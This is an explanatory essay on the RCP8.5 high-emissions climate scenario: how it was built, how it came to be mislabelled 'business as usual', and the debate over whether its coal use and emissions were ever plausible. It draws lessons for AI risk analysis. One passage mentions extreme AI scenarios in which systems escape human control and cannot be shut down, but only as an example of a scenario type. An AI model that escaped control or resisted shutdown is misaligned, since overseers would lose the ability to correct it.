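# Choosing extreme scenarios in AI risk analysis: lessons from the dispute over the RCP8.5 climate scenario

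## What was RCP8.5, and what is a scenario for?

RCP8.5 is a scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions that climate researchers used widely from about 2011. RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 refers to the extra heating reached by 2100, about 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth. It was the highest of four such pathways. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) ran its emissions through a simple climate model and found a median warming of 4.9°C by 2100 relative to 1850–1900, with a 5–95% range of 3.7°C to 6.5°C.

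RCP8.5 was designed as a high-end case, but many later papers presented it as "business as usual". In April 2026 ScenarioMIP, the research group that designs the emissions scenarios climate modellers share, declared the emission levels of RCP8.5's successor implausible. The dispute over how RCP8.5 was used is relevant to anyone who studies extreme futures, including people who analyse the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

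### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Much of the dispute depends on the differences between a scenario, a projection and a forecast, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, given a consistent set of assumptions. A projection is what follows from those assumptions, often worked out with a model. Neither involves a claim that the assumptions will hold, but a forecast does. The California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, which repeats the IPCC's wording, describes a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually with probabilities attached.

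Suppose a town uses 10 million litres of water a day. A planner creates a scenario in which the population grows by 2 percent a year for 35 years and each person keeps using as much water as now. Under these assumptions, the population doubles, which gives a projection of 20 million litres a day. To forecast how much water the town will actually need, she would also have to judge how likely 2 percent growth is, whether habits will change and what the town council will do. She might then expect 13 million litres, with a one in ten chance of more than 16 million.

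The 20-million-litre case is also a baseline scenario, because it leaves out any new policy. If the planner keeps the same population growth but adds water meters that cut each person's use by a quarter, she has a mitigation scenario in which the town needs 15 million litres. The 5-million-litre difference is the effect of the meters. The comparison works because nothing else changed, whether or not anyone expects the baseline to come true. The IPCC (2014) called baselines "counterfactual constructions" and said that they are not predictions. Some climate baselines contain no climate policy, while others keep the policies already in force and leave out only further ones.

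### From emissions to warming

A climate scenario involves a longer chain of calculation than the town's water supply, and different models handle different links.

The chain begins with integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and land use together. Researchers feed in assumptions about population, income, technology and policy, and the models return the amounts of fuel burned, land cleared and gas emitted. Researchers then convert these emissions into concentrations, the amount of each gas in the air. Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit, so a simple model of the carbon cycle estimates how much stays in the air. A chemistry model estimates the concentrations of short-lived substances such as ozone.

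Higher concentrations change the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Scientists call this change radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. A forcing of 8.5 is roughly the power of one household LED bulb on every square metre of the planet. Finally, large climate models simulate how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice respond, and produce temperatures, rainfall and other results. These models need so much computing power that research groups can run only a handful of scenarios through them, so it matters a good deal which ones they choose.

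In the experiments with the RCPs, climate modellers generally took the concentrations as given rather than calculating them from emissions. This made the results of different groups easy to compare, but it left out part of the uncertainty. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes tests in which researchers started from the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead. On average, the models produced 44 parts per million more CO2 in the air and a forcing of about 8.75 watts per square metre. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt points out that lower emissions can also lead to similar impacts if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if warming causes the land and oceans to leave more carbon in the air.

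### How researchers chose the four pathways

Before the RCPs, researchers developed scenarios in sequence. They wrote social and economic storylines, derived emissions from them, and passed the emissions to climate modellers, who had to wait for them. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss et al., 2010) objected that this process slowed the exchange of information between physical, biological and social scientists. Climate modellers also needed their inputs by 2010 to meet the deadline for the IPCC's next assessment, planned for 2013.

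The solution was to work in parallel. One group would pick a few concentration pathways from published studies and hand them to the climate modellers immediately, while others wrote the detailed social and economic stories. The designers reviewed 324 published scenarios, of which 37, from seven modelling teams, met their criteria. An expert meeting in September 2007 settled on four levels of forcing in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. Together they covered nearly the whole range in the literature. The designers wanted gaps of about 2 watts so that the climate results would be distinguishable, and an even number of pathways so that none would sit clearly in the middle. Each pathway is called "representative" because it stands for many possible scenarios that lead to a similar forcing.

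Four teams, in Austria, Japan, the United States and the Netherlands, each used their own model to produce one pathway. Only the Austrian one, RCP8.5, was a baseline; the others included policies to cut emissions. Unlike the 5 million litres in the water meter example, the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 does not show what policy achieves, because the pathways also differ in their assumptions about population, technology and land. Moss and colleagues warned that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three.

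The detailed stories appeared in 2017, about five years later than planned, as the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five broad accounts of how societies might develop. Only one of them, a world of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, could produce a forcing as high as 8.5 watts per square metre. It became the basis of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The two scenarios give a climate model much the same forcing, but they describe very different societies. In RCP8.5 the population keeps growing and incomes rise slowly, while in SSP5-8.5 the population peaks around 2050 and then declines, and incomes rise very fast.

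### The assumptions behind RCP8.5

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the original version in detail. The team, based at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, started from an older IPCC storyline in which countries trade little energy or technology and rely on their own resources. Their energy model, MESSAGE, divides the world into eleven regions and calculates the cheapest energy system that meets demand under a given set of assumptions.

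Those assumptions push demand up and keep the energy supply dirty. World population reaches 12 billion in 2100. Income per person grows slowly, to about $20,000 a year in 2005 dollars, well below the median of the scenarios published at the time. The income gap between poor and rich countries barely narrows. Technology also improves slowly, and the energy needed for each dollar of output falls by 0.5 percent a year, half the average rate from 1940 to 2000. With more people and little gain in efficiency, demand for primary energy almost triples over the century.

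Fossil fuels meet most of that demand. Riahi and colleagues assumed that solar, wind and other alternatives would become only modestly cheaper, and that there would be large supplies of oil and gas that are hard to extract. As conventional oil runs short in their model, producers turn to tar sands and oil shale, and also make liquid fuel from coal. The enormous growth they assumed in coal use later drew heavy criticism. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster give the increase as fivefold by 2100, whereas Riahi and colleagues wrote of almost tenfold. The two figures probably start from different years, since world coal use rose quickly after 2000.

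As a result, annual CO2 emissions in RCP8.5 triple by 2100, according to Hausfather and colleagues. Riahi and colleagues report that emissions of all greenhouse gases together triple between 2000 and 2100, with energy-related CO2 responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Most of the rest comes from fertiliser use, livestock and rice farming.

RCP8.5 is a high case for greenhouse gases, but it is not extreme in every respect. Total world economic output is in the middle of the range in the literature. Air pollution declines because Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would carry out the clean-air laws they had already passed or planned. Global sulphur dioxide emissions fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030.

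Riahi and colleagues also used RCP8.5 as a baseline in the strict sense. They kept its storyline, added limits on emissions, and ran MESSAGE again. Bringing the forcing down to 6 watts required avoiding about 40 percent of the century's CO2 emissions; 4.5 watts required avoiding 60 percent, and 2.6 watts 87 percent. Unlike a comparison between the official RCPs, comparing these runs with RCP8.5 isolates the effect of policy, though only for a world that would otherwise have followed RCP8.5.

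### What the 90th percentile means

When the designers selected RCP8.5, its forcing in 2100 was higher than in about nine in ten of the baseline scenarios published by then. Around 40 published scenarios reached a similar level, so it was not a lone outlier.

The percentile describes where RCP8.5 sits among published scenarios, so it does not mean that a world without climate policy had a one-in-ten chance of ending up at or above RCP8.5. Modellers write scenarios to answer particular questions or to try out a model, not to sample possible futures at random. A team that publishes twenty variants of a coal-heavy future adds twenty entries without making that future any likelier, and a future that nobody thought to model is not counted. Kikstra, Gidden and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, call such collections "unstructured, serendipitous"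 and propose weighting the entries for relevance, quality and diversity before drawing statistics from them. The collection also depends on how the IPCC gathers scenarios. Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, traces the IPCC's procedures partly to its position between science and policy.

If ten consultants each send the town planner a water scenario, and the one with 20 million litres is the second highest, she learns something about what consultants choose to study, but not how likely the town is to need 20 million litres.

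The percentile also depends on which scenarios one counts. Hausfather's 2019 article puts RCP8.5's forcing around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios but around the 98th percentile of all published scenarios, which include futures with strong climate policy.

Researchers who tried to estimate the probability of RCP8.5 got very different answers. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5 percent chance among possible futures without climate policy. He also cites a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35 percent. The two estimates measure slightly different things. The experts judged a scenario assuming no climate policy, while the study estimated an exceedance probability, the chance that the outcome is at least as severe as a stated level. An exceedance probability is usually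 more useful, because any exact path of emissions over ninety years has almost no chance of coming true.

A claim about how likely a scenario is needs an argument about how the world might develop. Detlef van Vuuren, one of the designers of the RCPs, told Hausfather that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 require several things to happen together, such as high population growth and heavy use of coal, whereas many different combinations lead to a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre. If four independent conditions each had a one-in-three chance, all four would occur together only about once in 80 cases. This calculation can make an extreme case look rarer than it is, because real conditions such as poverty, fast population growth and slow technical progress tend to occur together. The designers declined to assign any probability to the individual pathways.

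### The uses of an extreme scenario

A scenario can be useful without being likely, and climate researchers have had several reasons to want a very high one.

One use of an extreme scenario is to learn how a system responds. Strong heating makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather, much as a large dose makes a drug's effect easier to detect. It may also reveal tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. For some questions, high-emissions runs were the only practical source of data. In its last assessment, the IPCC averaged model results at fixed levels of warming, and Schmidt reports that only the SSP5-8.5 runs allowed such averages at 3°C and 4°C.

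Researchers also use a high case to bound a range. Ice-sheet modeling groups used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 as the high and low ends of a joint study. Even under RCP8.5, none of the models simulated Greenland's ice melting as fast as scientists have observed. Schmidt suggests that when a model responds too weakly, a higher forcing than expected might give the more likely result. This is a fair reason to include a high case, but a weak argument for any particular number, because the extra forcing may not cancel out the model's weak response. A high case does not mark the limit of what can happen, and the RCPs' designers cautioned against reading them as absolute bounds.

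A third use is the stress test, which checks whether a plan or institution would survive a severe assumed event. The planner might ask whether the reservoir and pipes would cope with 20 million litres a day, even though she expects 13 million. MIT's *Climate Scenarios*, a public explainer from June 2026, compares planning for unlikely but very harmful outcomes, called tail risks, with insuring a house against fire. In the accompanying podcast, the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel imagines a parent whose daughter could catch the school bus by running across a busy road, with a 2 percent chance of being hit. The parent does not let her run, even though she would most probably arrive safely.

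Lastly, an extreme scenario can serve as a warning by showing people an outcome while they can still avoid it. Schmidt, having seen the model results, says that worlds 2, 3 or 4 degrees warmer are worth avoiding.

These uses do not all need the same degree of plausibility. The cause of strong heating hardly matters to someone studying how ice responds to it, and Schmidt calls the route by which models reach a given temperature "basically irrelevant" for that kind of work. A stress test needs more plausibility, because preparing for a severe event costs money that a town could spend on something else. A warning probably needs the most, because the people it is meant to alarm can reasonably ask how the scenario would come about and how likely it is.

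People who analyse the risks of AI now write scenarios too. Some describe gradual changes in work or security, and others are extreme, such as a future in which AI systems escape human control and nobody can shut them down. These analysts have to decide what to call their scenarios, whether to give them a probability, which decisions should depend on them and when to withdraw them. They can go wrong by presenting an extreme case as the future they expect, or by discarding it because they do not expect it.

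## How did a high-end scenario come to be called business as usual?

The team that built RCP8.5 first described it as "business as usual" in a narrow sense, and many other people repeated the phrase in a broader sense.

In the narrow sense, business as usual means only that governments adopt no climate policy, which is true of many possible futures, some with high emissions and some with much lower ones. In the broader sense, it means the future to expect if present trends and policies continue. RCP8.5 was business as usual in the narrow sense. Its designers did not think it was the expected future, but anyone who saw it called business as usual in a newspaper or an abstract would probably have thought it was.

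### What the developers wrote

Riahi, Grübler and Nakicenovic described A2r, the direct predecessor of RCP8.5, in a 2006 working paper, *IIASA Greenhouse Gas Initiative (GGI) Long-term Emissions and Climate Stabilization Scenarios*, and published a journal version in 2007. The working paper contains three baselines. The team designed A2r to sit in the upper part of the published range of emissions and B1 to sit in the lower part, and called these two "more extreme". They described the third, B2, which sat between them, as "dynamics as usual", with economic growth that largely followed twentieth-century experience.

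Annual carbon emissions in 2100 were almost 30 billion tonnes in A2r, 14 billion in B2 and 5 billion in B1. So the team already had a scenario that roughly continued past trends, B2, and its emissions in 2100 were about half those in A2r.

Riahi and colleagues put "comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions" in the title of their 2011 paper on RCP8.5 and placed the scenario at the upper bound of the RCPs. But later in the paper they called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case", and in the conclusions "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Both times they were comparing it with other published scenarios, so a careful reader could tell they meant that its emissions were high compared with other baselines.

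The word "conservative" added to the confusion. Riahi and colleagues apparently meant that they had assumed little technical progress, but many people take a conservative estimate to be one that stays close to past experience. In 2019, two commenters argued about this under *What's the worst case?*, a blog post by Judith Curry, a climatologist who had criticised the use of RCP8.5. One defended the developers, saying that they had written only of a conservative case and that other people had later shortened the phrase. The other replied that a conservative forecast departs less from established trends, not more.

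Keywan Riahi, the lead author, later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer" about the meaning of business as usual. Detlef van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario". That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which uses the phrase twice, unless van Vuuren meant it in the broader sense.

### How the label spread

According to Hausfather, the label became common in research papers after the IPCC's assessment of 2013 and 2014. An early example outside the journals is *Risky Business*, a 2014 report on what climate change could cost the American economy. The investor Tom Steyer, the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and the former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson each gave the project $500,000. Heins's *Climate Cooking* reproduces a critique of the report based on the work of the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. *Risky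 Business* called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory" and centred its economic analysis on it. It also suggested that a policy change could move the world from one RCP to another, although the scenarios' designers had warned against using RCP8.5 as the reference for the other three.

RCP8.5 also featured prominently in the US government's 2017 *Climate Science Special Report*. In November 2018 Curry (2018) wrote that the new US National Climate Assessment showed the world to be on track for RCP8.5, and objected that this was an extreme scenario, not business as usual. Saying the world is on track for a scenario is different from saying the scenario is business as usual, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a research group at the University of Victoria in Canada, pointed out in 2021 that the scenarios do not lead to very different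 climates until near the middle of the century, so a world that resembles RCP8.5 for a decade or two can still end up far below it.

Some people outside the field had objected early. In a 2015 guest post on Curry's blog, Larry Kummer called RCP8.5 a "useful worst case scenario". The objection reached a much larger audience in January 2020, when Hausfather and Glen Peters, a climate researcher based in Norway, published a comment in *Nature* that called the business-as-usual story misleading. Fabius Maximus (2020), a blog that had long criticised the label, welcomed a BBC headline that called the worst emissions scenario "exceedingly unlikely". The same post said it was absurd for sceptics to dismiss RCP8.5 as bad science or as impossible.

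In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) blamed the survival of the "business as usual" label on a failure of self-correction in science. They called the misuse of scenarios "pervasive and consequential" and ranked it among the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. Chris Field, who had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the label in a response to a paper by Pielke and Ritchie. Heins reproduces part of that response in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*. Field and McNutt wrote that scientists had long described RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway, with continued reliance on fossil fuels and no climate policies, and that this "remains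 100% accurate".

By that definition they were right. But the definition also fits every other baseline that relies on fossil fuels, including those with far lower emissions, so it gives no reason to reserve the name for the highest one. Pielke and Ritchie were attacking a broader sense of the term than the one Field and McNutt were defending.

### How many studies used it

Researchers' mentions of RCP8.5 are easier to count than the times they called it business as usual. Hausfather wrote in 2019 that "hundreds" of papers had used the label, but did not explain how he arrived at that number.

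The larger figures come from Google Scholar searches. *Between the Implausible and the Impossible*, a polemic against the scenario, reports that more than 8,500 papers used the disputed baselines from the start of 2020 to mid-June 2021, or about 16 a day. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, the energy analyst Michael Liebreich counts 105,000 papers that mention RCP8.5, including 2,290 from the first months of 2026. He says many of them, "perhaps the majority", use it inappropriately.

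These totals show that the scenario was extremely popular, but not how many papers misused it, because a search for its name also finds papers that ran all four pathways, correctly called it a high-end case, or criticised it. Schmidt calls counting mentions "dumb and lazy". He is right that mentioning the scenario is not the same as misusing it, but that does not mean misuse was rare.

Reading a random sample of 400 of these papers would be enough to estimate the share that call RCP8.5 business as usual to within about 5 percentage points. Without such a sample, "hundreds" is a reasonable lower estimate, and any higher figure is a guess.

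### Why the label stuck

Hausfather and colleagues attribute the label partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Once climate modellers had ready-made concentrations to work with, the two groups had less reason to talk. Peters told Hausfather that climate modellers had essentially stopped needing the energy modellers, whose more detailed discussions went on in a "parallel literature". He thought that by 2019 only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers in either field understood why the RCPs and SSPs were developed.

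In AEI's *Climate science is about to make a huge mistake*, Pielke blames climate modellers' impatience with the old step-by-step process and calls the separation of social assumptions from climate inputs "a fateful mistake". He has a point, since climate modellers now received their inputs without the social assumptions behind them. But the designers meant the separation to be temporary. If the SSPs had appeared on time, impact researchers would have had several no-policy futures to compare before calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" became a habit.

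It was also unfortunate that the RCPs included only one scenario without climate policy, RCP8.5. In the two earlier sets of scenarios that climate researchers used widely, every scenario was a baseline, meaning a future without climate policy. A researcher who wanted such a future had several to choose from and was unlikely to mistake one for the only possibility. Anyone who used the RCPs to compare action with inaction had to use RCP8.5 for inaction, and because it was the highest scenario in the set, inaction looked like the worst case.

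RCP6.0 was an alternative to RCP8.5 as a baseline. The designers had written that it could represent either a medium baseline or weak climate policy, and many published baselines reached about the same forcing. But the model run behind RCP6.0 included climate policy, so it was an awkward choice for a study of what would happen without any.

Climate modellers also liked RCP8.5 because its strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Suppose maize yields in a region vary by about 10 percent from year to year, and researchers want to detect a lasting change of 3 percent under a moderate scenario or 12 percent under a high one. The number of simulated years they need falls with the square of the change, so the high scenario requires only about a sixteenth as many. This was a good reason to run RCP8.5 first, and sometimes to run it alone, regardless of how likely the scenario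 was. But a reader who sees the same scenario in study after study may well conclude that it is the expected one.

The developers did little to prevent this, because they attached no likelihoods to their scenarios. Riahi, Grübler and Nakicenovic explained in 2006 that they did not consider their three scenarios equally likely, but had no scientifically rigorous way to rank them and thought any ranking would be arbitrary. Hausfather and Peters argue that people who are given scenarios without likelihoods will assign their own. In a reply summarised by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy hold that scenarios are planning tools and that nobody has a way to quantify how likely they are.

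Both sides could be right. It may be impossible to give a defensible probability for a path of emissions over ninety years, and people will still want to know which path to expect. If the developers do not tell them, they will look for clues in the names, the order of the list or the colour of the line on the graph. Users would have learned a good deal, even without a probability, from a note wherever the climate data appeared that most published baselines had lower emissions than RCP8.5. A writer who publishes a frightening AI scenario without commenting on its likelihood leaves readers to guess in much the same way.

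Finally, researchers kept using RCP8.5 because others had used it before. Hausfather notes that it resembled two high scenarios from earlier IPCC reports, and that climate modellers kept the same level of forcing in the next round so that they could compare results. When the forcing is the same, any difference in warming between an old model and a new one comes from the models. Comparability is a sound reason to reuse an input, but scientists who do so can easily repeat its description as well. Pielke says the field became "locked in" to flawed scenarios.

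Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, connect several of these causes. Researchers in different disciplines made competing demands on the same scenarios, and people eventually confused exploratory scenarios with policy-relevant ones. Physicists wanted strong heating, while economists wanted to know what would happen if governments did nothing more. RCP8.5 suited the physicists well, and the economists used it because the data were available.

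### Scenarios that were old before anyone used them

The time it takes to produce climate projections made the problem worse. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the timeline of CMIP6, the round of coordinated climate-model runs that included SSP5-8.5. Work on the scenario data started in 2015, and the last climate-model runs finished in 2020, when the first five years of the projected period had passed.

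Researchers who study impacts had to wait even longer. Climate models divide the world into large grid cells, so these researchers first had to estimate local conditions from the model results, a step called downscaling. They also had to correct the models' systematic errors by comparing the results with observations before they could estimate effects on harvests or rivers. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the IPCC's working group on impacts could make only limited use of the CMIP6 scenarios in its 2022 report because too few studies had appeared in time.

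The storyline behind RCP8.5 comes from an IPCC report published in 2000. The Austrian team revised the numbers in 2006, lowering the projected world population in 2100 from 15 billion to 12 billion, and updated them again for the 2011 paper. If Liebreich's search is right, more than two thousand papers published in early 2026 still mentioned RCP8.5.

A scenario may no longer represent "business as usual" but still be good for studying how ice sheets respond to heat. The label goes out of date as governments pass laws and technologies become cheaper in ways the scenario did not include. Schmidt makes this point about the earliest scenarios, which assumed no climate policy at all. Since then, he writes, "'business' is no longer 'usual'". He thinks scenarios could be updated every year if funders made this a priority, whereas an update now seems to take a decade.

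But the delay does not explain why RCP8.5 was called business as usual, because it was already near the top of the published baselines when it was new. Producing scenarios faster would have given researchers more recent numbers, but they could still have mistaken the highest scenario for the expected one.

### "Low, middle and high"

Schmidt also defends the climate modellers. He argues that they need a low, a middle and a high scenario, and that the reasons behind each one, such as whether the world's economic blocs cooperate, are of secondary interest because a climate model responds only to the gases and other inputs it receives. He adds that critics of RCP8.5 generally accept such uses as legitimate. Pielke replied under the post that he had long recognised legitimate uses for extreme, exploratory scenarios.

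This is a good defence of using RCP8.5 but a weaker defence of calling it business as usual, because a modeller who needs a high scenario can call it "high". Climate modellers were also never the only people to use their results, and the reasons behind the emissions are important to some of the others. Schmidt himself writes that consultants and banks have treated CMIP6 projections as real predictions, and that people who plan for a changing climate have often assumed that particular pathways were the most likely ones.

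Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, proposed judging scientific criticisms by how many edits they would require. His four-step scale runs from rewriting every paper from scratch to editing a sentence or two. He wrote that if the dispute only led people to stop using the term "business as usual", that was fine with him but "not very substantive".

For some papers he is surely right. A study of how an ice sheet responds to strong heating could replace "business as usual" with "high emissions" without changing any results. But *Risky Business* presented the damage under RCP8.5 as the most likely result of inaction, so a lower baseline would have meant recalculating the costs. Studies that used the gap between RCP8.5 and a lower pathway to measure the benefits of climate policy would also need new calculations. On Schmidt's scale, these are major revisions. The search totals don't show how many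 papers are of each kind.

### The IPCC's correction

Schmidt mentioned in January 2020 that the most recent IPCC report had suggested dropping the term "business as usual". In June 2021, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium recommended replacing it with "high-emissions scenario". The consortium noted that emergency planners would still want RCP8.5 because they prepare for unlikely disasters.

The clearest correction came in the IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions (mitigation). In a chapter of that report, Keywan Riahi and colleagues wrote that high-end scenarios like RCP8.5 can be very useful for exploring high-end risks but are not typical business-as-usual projections and "should therefore not be presented ...". Riahi, the chapter's first author, had also led the 2011 paper that described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario".

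## Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

The IPCC's correction settled what to call RCP8.5, but not whether the world could ever have followed it. Researchers have given three different answers.

Pielke argues in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* (2026) that RCP8.5 was never plausible. He compares it to extrapolating the height of his son, who grew from 5 feet at age 12 to 6 feet at 16. At that rate, his son would have been 9 feet tall at 28, but he stopped at 6 feet 2 inches. The family made sure he ate well and saw a doctor. It would be a mistake to credit their care with keeping him under 9 feet, because people do not keep growing at that rate. Pielke thinks scientists who credit climate policy with averting RCP8.5 are making the same mistake.

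Much of his evidence comes from Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, two researchers at the University of British Columbia. In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017), they called RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely" because it relied on far more coal than they thought anyone could profitably mine.

Hausfather and Peters describe RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case that later became implausible. In their 2020 comment in *Nature*, they argued that it was becoming less plausible as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Hausfather and colleagues add that the future looked different in 2011, when global emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. In 2026, Van Vuuren gave much the same explanation for the change and also credited climate policy.

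Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the scenario as a useful tool for measuring climate risk, especially up to mid-century. They found that the scenario's total emissions were within 1 percent of the real total up to then, and called its emissions in 2100 "still highly plausible".

### How much coal is there?

The case against RCP8.5's coal use depends on the difference between reserves and resources. Reserves are surveyed deposits that companies could profitably mine with present technology. Resources are all the coal thought to be in the ground, including seams too deep or thin to mine and some that nobody has found yet.

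Reserves are much smaller than resources, but they are not a fixed limit. If the price rises or mining improves, some resources become reserves. The world's oil reserves, for example, have for decades equaled between 20 and 50 years of production, because companies keep adding reserves as they use up the old ones.

Energy modellers assumed the same would happen with coal. Many relied on a method that the energy researcher Hans-Holger Rogner published in 1997. Rogner took the highest plausible estimates of how much oil, gas and coal the ground contains. He then assumed extraction would become 1 percent more productive each year, so that a barrel of oil that cost $40 to produce would cost about $24 after 50 years. He priced every deposit as if all those improvements had already happened. Models that used his figures directly could therefore draw on enormous amounts of cheap coal from the start.

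MESSAGE, the model behind RCP8.5, used a supply curve of this kind. The model's geological constraint was very generous, but Pielke goes a little too far when he writes that it had none. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi point out that nobody had tested the assumed rate of improvement against data for any fuel. In their own tests, Rogner's theory explained the running costs of oil and gas production since the 1970s well but did not fit the history of coal.

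*The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, an earlier working paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), examines that history. It reports that the price and production of hard coal had both roughly doubled since 2000. According to the theory, higher prices should have turned more resources into reserves, but reserves fell by about 15 percent. Since around 1990, estimates of the energy in the world's hard coal reserves had fallen by two-thirds. Reserves had dropped from more than 300 years of production to less than 100.

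Mining used up part of the coal, but geologists also learned that much of it had never been worth mining. When the US Geological Survey checked older estimates, it found regions where companies could profitably extract only about 10 percent of the coal originally counted. Modern mining machines are more productive than older methods, but they need simple, accessible seams. The switch to these machines helped cut Germany's estimated reserves by 90 percent.

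Ritchie and Dowlatabadi compared these figures with 200 baseline scenarios from the IPCC's 2014 report. In the median scenario, the world uses about 500 exajoules of coal in 2100, more than three times as much as in 2016. (The world used about 560 exajoules of energy from all sources in 2016.) Recent estimates of recoverable coal range from 8,000 to 25,500 exajoules. If coal use rose in a straight line from its 2016 level to that median, the world would burn about 27,000 exajoules by 2100, slightly more than the highest estimate, and it would burn even more under RCP8.5.

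Coal use per person had stayed roughly level since the 1920s, apart from a rise during China's recent boom, but 98 percent of the IPCC's baseline scenarios showed it growing for an extended period. RCP8.5 also relied on making liquid fuel from coal, a process that supplied much less than 1 percent of the world's liquid fuels in 2017.

This is strong evidence against the coal use in RCP8.5, but a future discovery could weaken it. For example, underground coal gasification, in which engineers burn coal where it lies and collect the gas, could expand reserves by up to 300 percent if it worked in deep seams. But inventors first proposed it in 1868, and no one has yet shown that it works there over the long term. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi say that anyone who includes it in a baseline might as well include nuclear fusion. The designers of the 2026 scenarios are more open to such surprises. In a passage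 that Pielke quotes, they admit that their highest scenario uses more fossil fuel than the world's reserves contain, but say that better technology or higher prices could make it possible because it uses less than total resources.

A shortage of coal would not necessarily mean low emissions either, because people could burn something else. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) reports Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's finding that emissions would be 15 percent lower if natural gas replaced the missing coal in RCP8.5, and 30 percent lower if clean energy did. Emissions 15 percent below RCP8.5 would still be very high. So the coal argument counts heavily against the particular world that Riahi and colleagues described, but less heavily against very high emissions in general. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi acknowledge that modellers might find another way to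 reach the same forcing.

The choice of coal data also affects estimates of how likely RCP8.5 was. Another group of researchers had put the chance of exceeding it at 12 percent, using estimates of recoverable coal published between 1913 and 2008 and treating them all as equally good. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi replied that more than 30 percent of those estimates were above the highest modern figure, and that the probability would be "virtually zero" without them.

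### Did emissions follow RCP8.5?

In 2020, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered Hausfather and Peters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Each side published two pieces, counting the *Nature* comment. They disagreed partly because they were comparing different quantities.

Hausfather and Peters had looked mainly at current and projected annual emissions from fossil fuels. They used projections to 2040 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In these projections, emissions grow much more slowly than in RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters concluded that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, whereas RCP8.5 would lead to about 5°C.

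Schwalm and colleagues instead added up the CO2 that people emitted from 2005 to 2020. The total was within 1 percent of RCP8.5's. To extend the comparison to 2050, they took two IEA projections, one based on current policies and one on announced policies, and added emissions from industry and from land-use changes such as clearing forests. As the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium explains, RCP8.5 was the closest of the four pathways to both totals in 2030. But by 2050, the totals fell between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5.

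Cumulative emissions are slow to show a change in the trend of annual emissions. Suppose two countries each emit 30 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and their annual emissions grow by 0.8 million tonnes every year. After ten years, one country's emissions level off. Five years later, its annual emissions are about 10 percent lower than the other country's, but its total since the start is only 2 percent lower. If both trends continue until year 95, it will be emitting 38 million tonnes a year and the other country 106 million.

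The two sides also disagreed about emissions from land use. In their reply in PNAS, Hausfather and Peters argued that estimates of these emissions are highly uncertain, and that Schwalm and colleagues had assumed they would rise, whereas they fall in the RCPs. Extra CO2 from cleared forests can make up for a shortfall in CO2 from coal, so total emissions can match RCP8.5 even if emissions from the energy system do not. Hausfather and Peters calculated that cumulative emissions in 2030 and 2050 would be closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5.

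Schwalm and colleagues answered that the amount of CO2 in the air is what matters, and that RCP8.5 most closely matched the observed concentration. They added that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected.

Each side chose a reasonable quantity for its question. CO2 from a forest warms the planet as much as the same amount from a power station, so someone who wants to know how hot 2035 will be should count both. But someone asking whether the world is heading for RCP8.5's coal-powered future needs to look at fossil fuel emissions separately, and at the yearly figures as well as the total.

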